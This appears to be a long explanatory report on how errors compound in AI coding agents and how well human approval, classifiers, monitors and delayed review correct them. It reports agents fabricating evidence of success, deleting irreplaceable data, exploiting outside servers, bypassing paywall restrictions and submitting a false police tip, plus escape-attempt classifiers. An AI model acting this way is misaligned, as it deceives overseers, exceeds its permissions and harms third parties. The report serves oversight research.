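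| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

A wrong step made another far more likely, so errors are clearly not independent. But spells of wrong steps tended to be short. If the chance of an error depends only on the previous step, these rates imply an average spell of 1.7 steps in software and 2.4 in computer use. A spell can end without the agent repairing the damage, because a sensible command can still act on the wrong file.

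Software agents recovered far more often even though their reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to failing tests and error messages. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed that something was wrong, but had no comparable signal of whether a fix had worked. Without a visible fault, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, likewise notes that self-correction doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning without outside evidence.

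Rahman and colleagues' 72% and FeatureArc's 3.5% can both be right because they cover different errors. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the agent could repair a mistake at any point during a single task, usually with access to the project's tests. FeatureArc counted only errors that had already survived the agent's own checks. An agent is good at fixing errors its tools report while it works but poor at returning to work it has treated as finished.

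*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of seven 2025 models on terminal tasks. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. The other 1,184 runs failed, and each contained an error that the agent never fixed. Counting both groups, the agent recovered and succeeded in about 27% of the runs that contained an error. Rahman and colleagues found a similar recovery rate of 30.5% across all their runs. Both studies used public terminal runs, so some of their data may overlap.

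Agents can repair errors in longer projects when the harness is built for it. Orimo and colleagues ran research projects of roughly 100 steps that took one to several days without human intervention. A separate process that had not done the work reviewed each result. In one project, a simulation of lithium moving through a battery material, the reviewer detected at the eleventh task that the results varied oddly with temperature. The agent went back to the eighth task and repeated the work under stricter conditions.

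The agent's final estimate of the energy barrier was 0.23 electronvolts, compared with about 0.18 in the published study it was trying to reproduce. The developer chose these examples and gave no count of failed projects, and a person approved each plan before work began. The examples do show that an agent can sometimes find and undo a mistake it made several tasks earlier.

Progress on long tasks has also been faster than the original argument would lead us to expect. Rahman and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task coding agents can complete unsupervised doubles about every six months. In the formula, doubling the run length at the same success rate requires halving the share of steps with errors that are never repaired. Better models can do that by making fewer errors or by repairing more of them, and we can't tell which from task length alone.

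### Which errors fade, persist or grow

Errors get repaired when they quickly produce a specific signal, such as a compiler error, a rejected command or a failed test, and the agent acts on it. In *Failure as a Process*, successful and failed runs received error signals about equally often, but the agent responded to at least one of them in time in 92% of the successes and only 37% of the failures. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. An agent still trying to fix the same fault after a dozen steps has probably misdiagnosed it.

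Other errors persist because later work neither depends on them nor reveals them. Agents seldom break working behaviour as they extend a feature. This happened in only 3.3% of the FeatureArc runs whose new behaviour worked. The same stability preserves security flaws and unwanted design choices along with good code. Each of these errors may stay the same size while their number rises with every revision.

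Damage to data can persist even when the agent completes the task. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, some of them in runs that counted as solved. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one case, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, a loss that repairing later errors could not undo.

The errors that grow are mostly mistaken beliefs that later steps rely on. In *Failure as a Process*, unchecked assumptions about the task or the computer were the largest single cause of failed runs, at 30.7%. One agent saw that the `sudo` command, which runs programs with administrator rights, was missing. It concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder, and built everything in the wrong place. Rahman and colleagues also found that mistakes increasingly followed from earlier ones as a run went on, with the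 share of new mistakes falling from 58% in the first third to 39% in the last.

Whether an error fades, persists or grows often depends on what the agent can check. An error in a function's name fades if a test calls the function within the next few steps, persists if nothing ever calls it, and grows if the agent writes three more stages around the wrong name. Errors in the agent's understanding of the request are the most likely to grow unattended, because the agent writes its tests from the same understanding. In 239 FeatureArc stages where no earlier failure was to blame, the new behaviour was wrong even though the agent had tested every requirement and its tests had passed. More than half of these failures came from faulty logic or a misread specification.

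## How well did people correct agents when they checked every step?

The person who made a request may be the only one who can tell that an agent has misread it, and step-by-step approval gives them a chance to catch the mistake before each command runs. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, sort coding agents into levels by what a human still approves. At level 3, a person supervises the session and approves individual commands or risky steps. At level 4, they review only the finished outcome, such as a deployed app. How much safety is lost in moving from level 3 to level 4 depends on how much people were catching at level 3.

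### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic measured how well people review permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

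The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 of the commands it allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers would have been a weak second check because they refused only 5% of the commands the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

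They also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention from having to approve many mostly harmless actions. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster readers, so fatigue may not explain the whole fall.

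The study has other limits. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code or data at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Knowing about the evaluation could have made them more alert, or convinced them that nothing could go wrong. The study tested only one kind of error, a blatantly dangerous command, and Anthropic was testing its own product. These problems alone can't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often a developer would protect their own production database.

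The results also lack a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands that testers refused. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of permission prompts. Refusing 3% at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones, so a catch rate of 17% suggests that testers were reading at least some prompts early on. A rate of 5% is hardly better than chance. The comparison is rough because the refusal and catch rates come from different people doing different work.

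### What users refuse in daily work

The 3% comes from Anthropic's usage data, in which Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. The contrast with plans is more informative, because users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas a permission prompt shows one command with little indication of how it fits the task. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

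*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combined interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners, helps explain the high approval rate. Practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could see, such as outputs and file changes. They decided what to permit using rules of thumb about scope, risk, familiarity and fit with the task, and seldom fully assessed what the agent was about to do. These shortcuts save attention, but they can fail when a familiar command has an unfamiliar target. For example, a developer who has approved the same deletion command twenty times may not notice that it now points to the live database.

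By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, so they no longer checked those commands first. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

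Anthropic compared flagged real sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the testers' study because nobody assigned the modes at random. Some users may have kept manual approval because they were working on production systems, which would raise the 6.3% even if their approvals prevented a lot of harm.

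The shares also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic published neither the number of flagged sessions nor the total for each mode. Manual sessions may also have included commands that ran under a broad rule without anyone seeing them. The comparison is consistent with weak human review, but it can't measure how weak that review was.

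### Supervising a machine that seldom fails

Researchers were studying this problem decades before coding agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. Endsley and Kiris (1995) described the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", in which people who have left the work to a highly automated system understand the system's current state less well and are worse at taking over. Other studies found that reliable automation makes people complacent, so they monitor it less.

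Even someone who approves every command is doing work much like that of Bainbridge's supervisor. The machine does the job, nearly everything it does is fine, and the person waits for a rare exception. Clicking "allow" gives them no practice at the work itself, so the fall from 17% to 5% is unsurprising in light of the older research. That research also gives reason to worry about showing developers only the exceptions, because they would get even less practice at dealing with them.

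Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described the same loss of attention. One examined the AI's work at first, then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user's replies were mostly "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". People can correct the AI at every turn of a chat, but they don't always do so.

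### Confident reviewers and silent defects

The same researchers then ran an experiment in which 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Besides approving the code, participants could read and edit it, run their own examples and question the agent.

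People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable outcome. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few had accepted the result without checking it.

| How far the participant got | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
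| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The largest loss came when people checked the wrong thing. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but the defective version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code might not reveal the fault. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

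Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, their success rate rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, but their confidence hardly changed. Practice may account for part of the improvement.

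A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive. If a single success can restore someone's trust, 50 harmless prompts in a row may leave them with very little caution.

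The 39% can't be compared directly with the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a different choice of defects could have produced a very different average. Some participants also put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. Still, people who worked with the code caught a substantial share of defects that the automatic checks had missed.

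### What people understand after reviewing

A reviewer has to know how a program should work to recognise a fault, and using an agent can weaken that knowledge. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web-based variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code without access to the full program.

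The agent users built a more accurate game in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. When all the students then had to extend their programs using only the chatbot, the agent users' advantage largely disappeared. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the chatbot did better.

The agent users who reviewed its edits more closely understood more of the result, as these mean scores show.

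| How the student handled the agent's edits | Students | Comprehension | Background quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let them through by sending another prompt | 6 | 0.615 | 0.603 |
| Changed or rejected them | 15 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Accepted all files at once | 20 | 0.664 | 0.669 |
| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 0.777 | 0.714 |

Some students appear in more than one row. Those who reviewed file by file also knew more at the start, so the table doesn't show that careful review improved their understanding. They still scored below the average chatbot user. Balepur and colleagues suggest that code review, as current tools present it, may never replace writing code as a way to understand it.

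Both groups were present throughout and could correct their AI at any time. The difference in understanding arose because one group had stopped writing code, not because it had stopped supervising. A developer who approves every edit may therefore already have lost much of the knowledge that makes approval useful. The students who used the agent said they understood their code less well but still preferred it because it was quick and easy.

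The study used GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, and students who took part for course credit. Other studies with different participants found similar results. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 junior engineers took a comprehension test after coding with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower. Within the AI group, engineers who asked conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had the AI write the code scored below 40%. The engineers chose how to use the AI, so the weaker ones may have delegated more.

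*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals as they used an agent for a data-science hiring assessment. Participants who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and closely checked the agent's output, but they finished less of the assessment.

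### When the agent changes the person's mind

A person's corrections are most valuable on questions no test can settle, such as what to measure or which approach to take. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial that examined whether experts really make those decisions when they work with an agent. The full paper is *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin.

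Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options, and then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. One decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know the choice was random.

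On the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had had no influence. Analysts who had already taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if it disagreed than if it agreed. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069).

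Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Herdağdelen and colleagues can't tell whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

The agent's arguments changed the analyst's view of what to measure. In the thermostat comparison, this is like moving the dial, which is a different failure from not looking at the thermometer. Once an analyst has adopted the agent's view, they have no reason to object to work that follows from it, however carefully they check each step.

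Both options were always reasonable, so the trial doesn't show that the analysts made worse decisions, and taking the agent's advice may even have been sensible. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had severe flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That weakens the safeguard against choosing an analysis to suit the results, though a difference as large as 86% against 50% is unlikely to depend on such choices.

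### Was the human loop already open?

Unattended agents can still lose useful correction even if people approve nearly everything and miss most of what is dangerous, because correcting an agent involves more than approving its commands. Anthropic's testers made a single decision about a single command. A person in a chat can also refuse and say why, explain what they meant or redirect the work. Refusing a command stops only that command, while an instruction such as "use a copy of the database" can affect every later one.

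Experienced developers seem to rely on these other forms of control. Ferris and Bonilla cite a 2025 study that found these developers control agents by writing prompts, approving plans and validating results. The healthcare operator in their own case study also approved or revised the agent's proposed approach before it started work.

Ordinary users also object far more often when they can compare the work with what they want. They refuse 39% of plans but only 3% of commands, and Baumann and colleagues found that users push back after about 46% of turns. These figures count objections rather than errors caught, and the silent-defect experiment suggests that people miss many errors even when they look. Still, objections this frequent show that people were giving agents regular feedback.

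Even a weak correction can be worth a lot, as the small model of error shows. Suppose that at each step a person has a chance q of noticing the error carried over from earlier steps, and removes all of it when they do. With the carry-over a and noise of variance 1 as before, the variance of the error follows

V(t+1) = (1 − q) · a² · V(t) + 1

The table borrows the testers' catch rates for q, as an illustration only, since nobody measured how often they would notice accumulated errors.

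| Chance of correction at each step (q) | Long-run variance if errors persist (a = 1) | Long-run variance if errors grow (a = 1.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| 13.6% | 7.4 | 21.1 |
| 5% | 20 | No limit |
| 0% | No limit | No limit |

When errors persist without growing, even a 5% chance of correction at each step keeps them within bounds. When they grow by 5% a step, the chance of correction, q, has to exceed 1 − 1/a², where a is the growth factor of 1.05. That threshold is about 9.3%, so errors would grow out of control if a person's attention fell from 17% to 5%. The model makes correction easier than it would be after an irreversible command, because it gives the person a new chance to notice the error at every step.

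The claim that the loop was already open is therefore close to true for the veto of a person who has already clicked through dozens of prompts. On Anthropic's evidence, replacing that veto with a classifier makes blatantly dangerous commands much less likely to run. The claim is overstated for corrections to the direction of the work, which people make often, though they miss many faults and sometimes adopt the agent's view without noticing.

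## How long can a correction wait?

In the small model of error so far, each correction applies to the current version of the work. In an unattended run, the agent keeps working while a correction is on its way, so the correction may be based on a version that no longer exists.

### Where the time goes

Correction latency, the time or number of steps between an error and the correction that takes effect on it, has four parts.

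| Part | What makes it longer |
|---|---|
| From the error to a visible symptom | Nothing uses or tests the faulty part |
| From the symptom to someone looking | The agent runs unattended, or finished work waits for review |
| From looking to understanding | The symptom appears far from its cause |
| From understanding to a fix that takes effect | Later work depends on the error |

Suppose an agent removes a web page's search box at noon and keeps working, taking one action every ten seconds. Anyone who opened the page would see that the box was missing, but the developer is at lunch until one. The developer then takes ten minutes to work out what happened, and the agent takes another five to restore the box. The correction takes 75 minutes in total, or 450 actions, and four fifths of that time passes before anyone looks at the page.

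Zhang and colleagues measure "control lag" from when the harness detects an anomaly, which leaves out the first part of the delay and often the second. A harness with a control lag of one step could therefore still make a correction hours late.

Time matters less in a chat because the AI does nothing while it waits for a reply. Even if a user takes a week to answer, the delay is zero steps, and their correction still applies to the latest version.

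### Why a late correction can make things worse

Let β be the share of an error that each correction removes, and δ the number of steps by which the corrector's information is out of date. If errors persist without growing and no new ones appear, the error follows

e(t+1) = e(t) − β·e(t−δ)

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derives the condition under which this error dies away:

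0 < β < 2·sin(π/(4δ+2))

The paper models groups of AI agents that exchange claims while a verifier corrects them. Here, the whole error carries over from one step to the next, which is a special case of that model. The table gives the upper limit on β and shows, as an example, what happens to an error of 10 when each correction removes half of the error it is based on.

| Delay in steps (δ) | Highest stable β | An error of 10, corrected with β = 0.5 |
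|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Falls to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on |
| 1 | 1 | Overshoots to −2.5, then settles |
| 2 | 0.62 | Overshoots to −7.5, then settles slowly |
| 5 | 0.28 | Swings to −22.5, then to 46, and keeps growing |

With a delay of five steps, the error reaches zero after two corrections. But the next corrections still respond to the old error of 10, so they keep pushing the work further past the target. By the time corrections respond to the overshoot, it is larger than the original error. With a delay of 50 steps, corrections are stable only if each removes less than about 3% of the error.

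In coding, this can happen when someone makes a large correction based on an outdated version. Suppose a developer looks at an hour-old version of a shop's checkout, sees that it charges a penny too little, and tells the agent to add a penny to every total. If the agent has since fixed the rounding, every total is now a penny too high. The formula's remedy, a smaller correction, doesn't work here because the developer can't sensibly ask for a fifth of a penny. Instead, the developer can check the current version first, or state the target rather than the adjustment. If the instruction is that totals must match the invoices, the agent can check the current code against them.

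Itkin's paper covers errors that fade or persist. For errors that grow, the equation becomes e(t+1) = a·e(t) − β·e(t−δ), with a above 1. The correction strength β must be above a − 1 to outpace the growth, but low enough not to overshoot. These two limits meet when the delay δ reaches 1/(a − 1), and at that delay or longer, no fixed β brings the error under control. If errors grow by 5% a step, that delay is 20 steps.

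Real agents may not behave like this. Itkin warns that the experiments do not show that ordinary verification follows the equation. In one experiment, software calculated a correction with β = 0.5 and told agents to follow it as they estimated numbers. When the correction was based on estimates five steps old, the agents' estimates swung to both sides of the right answer in at least 96% of runs for each of five models, and in 58% for the sixth. When it was based on current estimates, this happened in no more than 4% of runs for any model. The experiment shows that agents can pass on a delayed correction that someone else has designed.

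A second experiment was closer to real checking. A verifier model commented on agents' answers to 400 factual questions and saw either the current answers or those from five steps earlier. The share of correct answers was 59.8% without the delay and 61.2% with it on one set of questions, and 78.1% and 79.1% on the other. Both differences could be due to chance. Itkin couldn't determine whether the delay made the answers fluctuate more, mainly because the agents often declined to answer.

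Many coding errors also can't be overcorrected. A search box, for example, is either there or missing. The formula is therefore more useful as a warning about making strong corrections based on old information than as a way to calculate how many steps an agent may run without correction.

### How early a run goes wrong

Studies of failed runs show how long the first part of the delay lasts. For each of their 1,184 failed terminal runs, Zhao and colleagues marked the error that decided the outcome, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of failure.

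| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Agent no longer recovers | About 12 |
| First visible sign, if there was one | About 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

In a typical failed run, the first sign of failure appeared after the agent could no longer recover. The time available for recovery varied greatly. The median was one step after the decisive error, and in 39% of the runs there was none, but 239 runs, about a fifth, stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

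In one run, an agent had to build a website inside an existing project. At step 2, its command to move into the project's folder failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, it had settled on the wrong folder, where it then wrote every page. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site to version control, so a developer waiting for an error message would have learned of the problem 21 steps late.

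Once a run became unrecoverable, the agent stopped quickly in only 18% of cases. In another 24%, it spent most of the remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 steps. In 26% of failed runs, it made up evidence of success, usually at or after the step where the run became unrecoverable. That can lengthen the delay, because someone who reads the final report sees a success.

An automatic monitor did little to shorten the wait. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs and asked it whether each run was already lost. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the lost runs and flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they became unrecoverable.

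These results come from 2025 models, and "unrecoverable" means only that the agent never recovered. People assigned the labels with an AI's help after reading the whole run, and they can misjudge which step mattered.

### Measuring the point of no return

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced that judgement with an experiment. They rebuilt the exact state of a failed run after a given step, let the agent continue from there many times with fresh randomness, and counted how often it succeeded. For a history h after t steps, out of a budget of B steps, the value they estimated is

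V(h) = probability of success from h with B − t steps left

They defined the point of no return as the earliest step from which V stays below 15% with 95% confidence. For example, if 24 out of 24 continuations fail, the upper limit on V is about 10%.

The main agent, the open model Qwen3.6-27B, had up to 100 steps for each programming task. Shen and colleagues studied 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. They chose these tasks because a failure on a task the agent could never solve has no turning point. They needed 15,576 continuations to study these runs.

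In one of these runs, the agent had to fix the spacing between subfigures in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. It confirmed the bug, and at step 5 it read the code for the class that represents a subfigure. Nine of 32 continuations from that step succeeded. At step 6, the agent decided that a different class, GridSpec, must control the spacing and searched for that instead. None of the 32 continuations from step 6 succeeded.

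Nothing looked wrong yet, because the agent had only run a harmless search. It stated its mistaken diagnosis in full at step 17 and made its first edit at step 23. The first explicit sign of failure came at step 31. At step 49 a test run passed even though the bug remained, and the agent's run ended at step 57. A developer who approved every edit would have seen the first edit 17 steps after the point of no return.

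Across the 47 runs, the largest fall in the chance of success came about 28% of the way through. In 35 of them it came at or before the first edit, and the step was usually a read. Approval prompts seldom cover reading, but agents often settle on the wrong idea while they read.

The point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest fall in the chance of success. The median gap was two steps in the 17 runs where a single step accounted for at least half of the total loss, and 13 steps in the other 30, where the loss was spread over many steps. With a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, the median gap across all runs was 19 steps.

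Part of this pattern comes from the step limit, since an agent that goes wrong at step 80 has only 20 steps left to recover. About 31% of the main agent's continuations and 58% of the weaker agent's ran out of steps. The results cover only two models, both from the same family.

The experiment supports the concern about labels. Shen and colleagues asked four AI models to mark the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the steps they marked, the agent's chance of success had not fallen, and 43 of the 162 marks came after the point of no return. A human annotator marked 23 runs, and ten of those marks came after that point. These results make the exact median reported by Zhao and colleagues, step 7, less certain, but they don't refute it, because that study used a different method. Both studies still place the turning point early in the run.

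Neither study measured how long a person can wait. V is the agent's chance of success when nobody helps it. A developer who tells the agent at step 31 to look at the subfigure class again gives it information that none of those continuations had, and may well rescue the task. The developer can also restart the task. Shen and colleagues restarted 30 runs early, at step 7 on average, and 39% of the new attempts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had carried on. For code in a sandbox, a late correction therefore mostly means lost time and discarded work.

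### When the permitted delay is zero

An action that nobody can undo has to be checked before it runs, because a later correction can only prevent the next one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes such a check for the company's evaluations. When a classifier flags an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

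Other actions are reversible but do more harm the longer they go uncorrected. If an agent publishes a password, the developer can change it within a minute, but anyone who used it in the meantime may already have copied the data it protected.

Research on how well agents recover provides little evidence about such cases. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews the evidence on agents in digital and physical settings and finds that researchers often test recovery only where they can reset the environment. The terminal and programming runs above are examples, since they all took place in disposable containers.

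On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported several unintended actions on real websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through an automated test. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the page's police tip form to say that it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

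The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote them had thought about dangerous actions but missed an ordinary one, and nobody who could have added it was watching.

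Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip. The police department called the delay of over two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It also said the tip had ended up as spam and never went to investigators.

The tip was visible as soon as it arrived, but only to people who had no way of knowing that an AI had written it. Anthropic had the records that could explain it, but didn't alert the police for 81 days. Almost all of the delay therefore came after the first visible sign of the problem, unlike in the terminal runs, where the failures were silent. Filing the tip as spam limited the harm, but a more convincing tip might have sent detectives after a false lead for weeks, and a later apology wouldn't have recovered that time.

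The report also described models that exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Until then, the company is relying on preventing these actions rather than on detecting them sooner.

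### When work arrives faster than people can review it

Even a conscientious team can end up with long delays if its agents produce more than it can read. Suppose a developer needs an average of 20 minutes to review a change and does nothing else for eight hours a day, so they can review 24 changes. If changes arrive at random and review times vary randomly, the standard formula for a single queue gives the average time from submission to the end of the review as

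W = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of changes the developer can review in a day and λ is the number that arrive.

| Changes arriving per day | Average time until reviewed |
|---|---|
| 12 | 40 minutes |
| 18 | 80 minutes |
| 22 | 4 working hours |
| 23 | 8 working hours |
| 24 or more | Grows without limit |

The delay rises slowly at first, then very fast. Going from 12 changes to 18 adds 40 minutes, while going from 22 to 23 adds half a working day. A team that judges its capacity by its experience with one agent may get no warning before it adds the agent that overloads it.

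Now suppose the developer runs five agents that each produce six changes a day. Each day 30 changes arrive and the developer reviews 24, so the backlog grows by six. After 20 working days, 120 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait five days. In those five days the agents will produce another 150 changes, some of which will build on the unreviewed one.

The delay affects the quality of correction well before that. By the end of the third day, a new change waits three quarters of a day, and more than 20 others arrive in the meantime. If each of those made an existing error 5% worse, the delay would already be too long for any fixed β to control the error.

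Rejected work makes the queue even longer. If a third of changes fail each review and come back, 18 new changes a day lead to 18 + 6 + 2 and so on, or 27 reviews a day. A load that looked comfortable is then more than the developer can handle. Stricter reviewers reach this point sooner, so a growing queue puts pressure on them to approve work they would otherwise send back.

The developer could also cut each review to ten minutes, which doubles their capacity to 48 a day and clears the backlog. But they would have less time to understand each change, and the faults they miss would remain uncorrected until something else reveals them.

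## Can the person who finally looks see the drift?

A reviewer who reaches a change after it has waited in the queue for days can correct only the errors they can find. Likewise, in control theory, any controller can correct a state only if it can infer that state from what it measures.

### What measurements can reveal

A system's state is the information that, together with its inputs, determines what it does next. The system is observable if someone can work out that state from its measured outputs over time.

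The state of a train travelling at constant speed consists of two numbers, its starting position x and its speed v. A sensor beside the track measures the train's position once a second and reads 100 metres, then 130. These readings give two equations, x = 100 and x + v = 130, so the speed must be 30 metres per second. If the only sensor is a speedometer, both readings give the same equation, v = 30, and further readings will never show where the train is. In general, a linear system whose state has n numbers is observable exactly when its first n measurements give n independent equations.

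Test results can have the same limitation as the speedometer. If no test covers the missing search box, running the tests again won't reveal the problem, so the reviewer needs a different measurement, such as opening the page. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* takes a similar lesson from early cybernetics, that someone can control a system without seeing inside it, but they have to probe it with inputs that get different responses depending on its state.

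Engineers can also make a system easier to observe. *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (2026) trained controllers whose actions revealed more about their state, with little loss in task performance. Those controllers were not language models, but people who build coding agents can similarly choose what the agent records and reports.

### What the reviewer gets

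After a long run, a reviewer may have four things to look at.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Final code | What the program now does | Actions outside the project, and why the agent chose this design |
| Test results | Faults that somebody wrote a test for | All other faults |
| The agent's report | What the agent presents as its work | Failed attempts, obstacles, doubts |
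| Full log | Every recorded action and its result | Unwritten reasoning, and wishes the person never stated |

Most reviewers don't use all four. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conventional review shows only the changed lines and the agent's own description. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who has passing tests and a short list of changes but may never have seen the riskiest decisions. Test results also become less useful as runs get longer, because a single pass or fail can't show which of several hundred steps went wrong. Chen and colleagues found this throughout their survey of research on long tasks.

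The log contains much more, but few people have time to read it. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) collected 102 failed coding runs with an average of about 52 steps and 5,568 characters per step, or roughly 288,000 characters per run. At six characters a word and 240 words a minute, one log would take more than three hours to read. About three quarters of it would be tool output, such as file listings and code.

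### Why slow drift is easy to miss

A sudden error changes a lot at once. If an agent deletes a search box, anyone who compares the page before and after can see the difference. In slow drift, each version differs only slightly from the one before, so every step looks reasonable.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to keep a photo gallery fast without visibly reducing picture quality. In each round, the agent compresses the pictures further, removing 3% of the remaining detail. The developer would notice a loss of 10%.

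| Version | Detail lost since the previous version | Detail lost since the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 3% | 11% |
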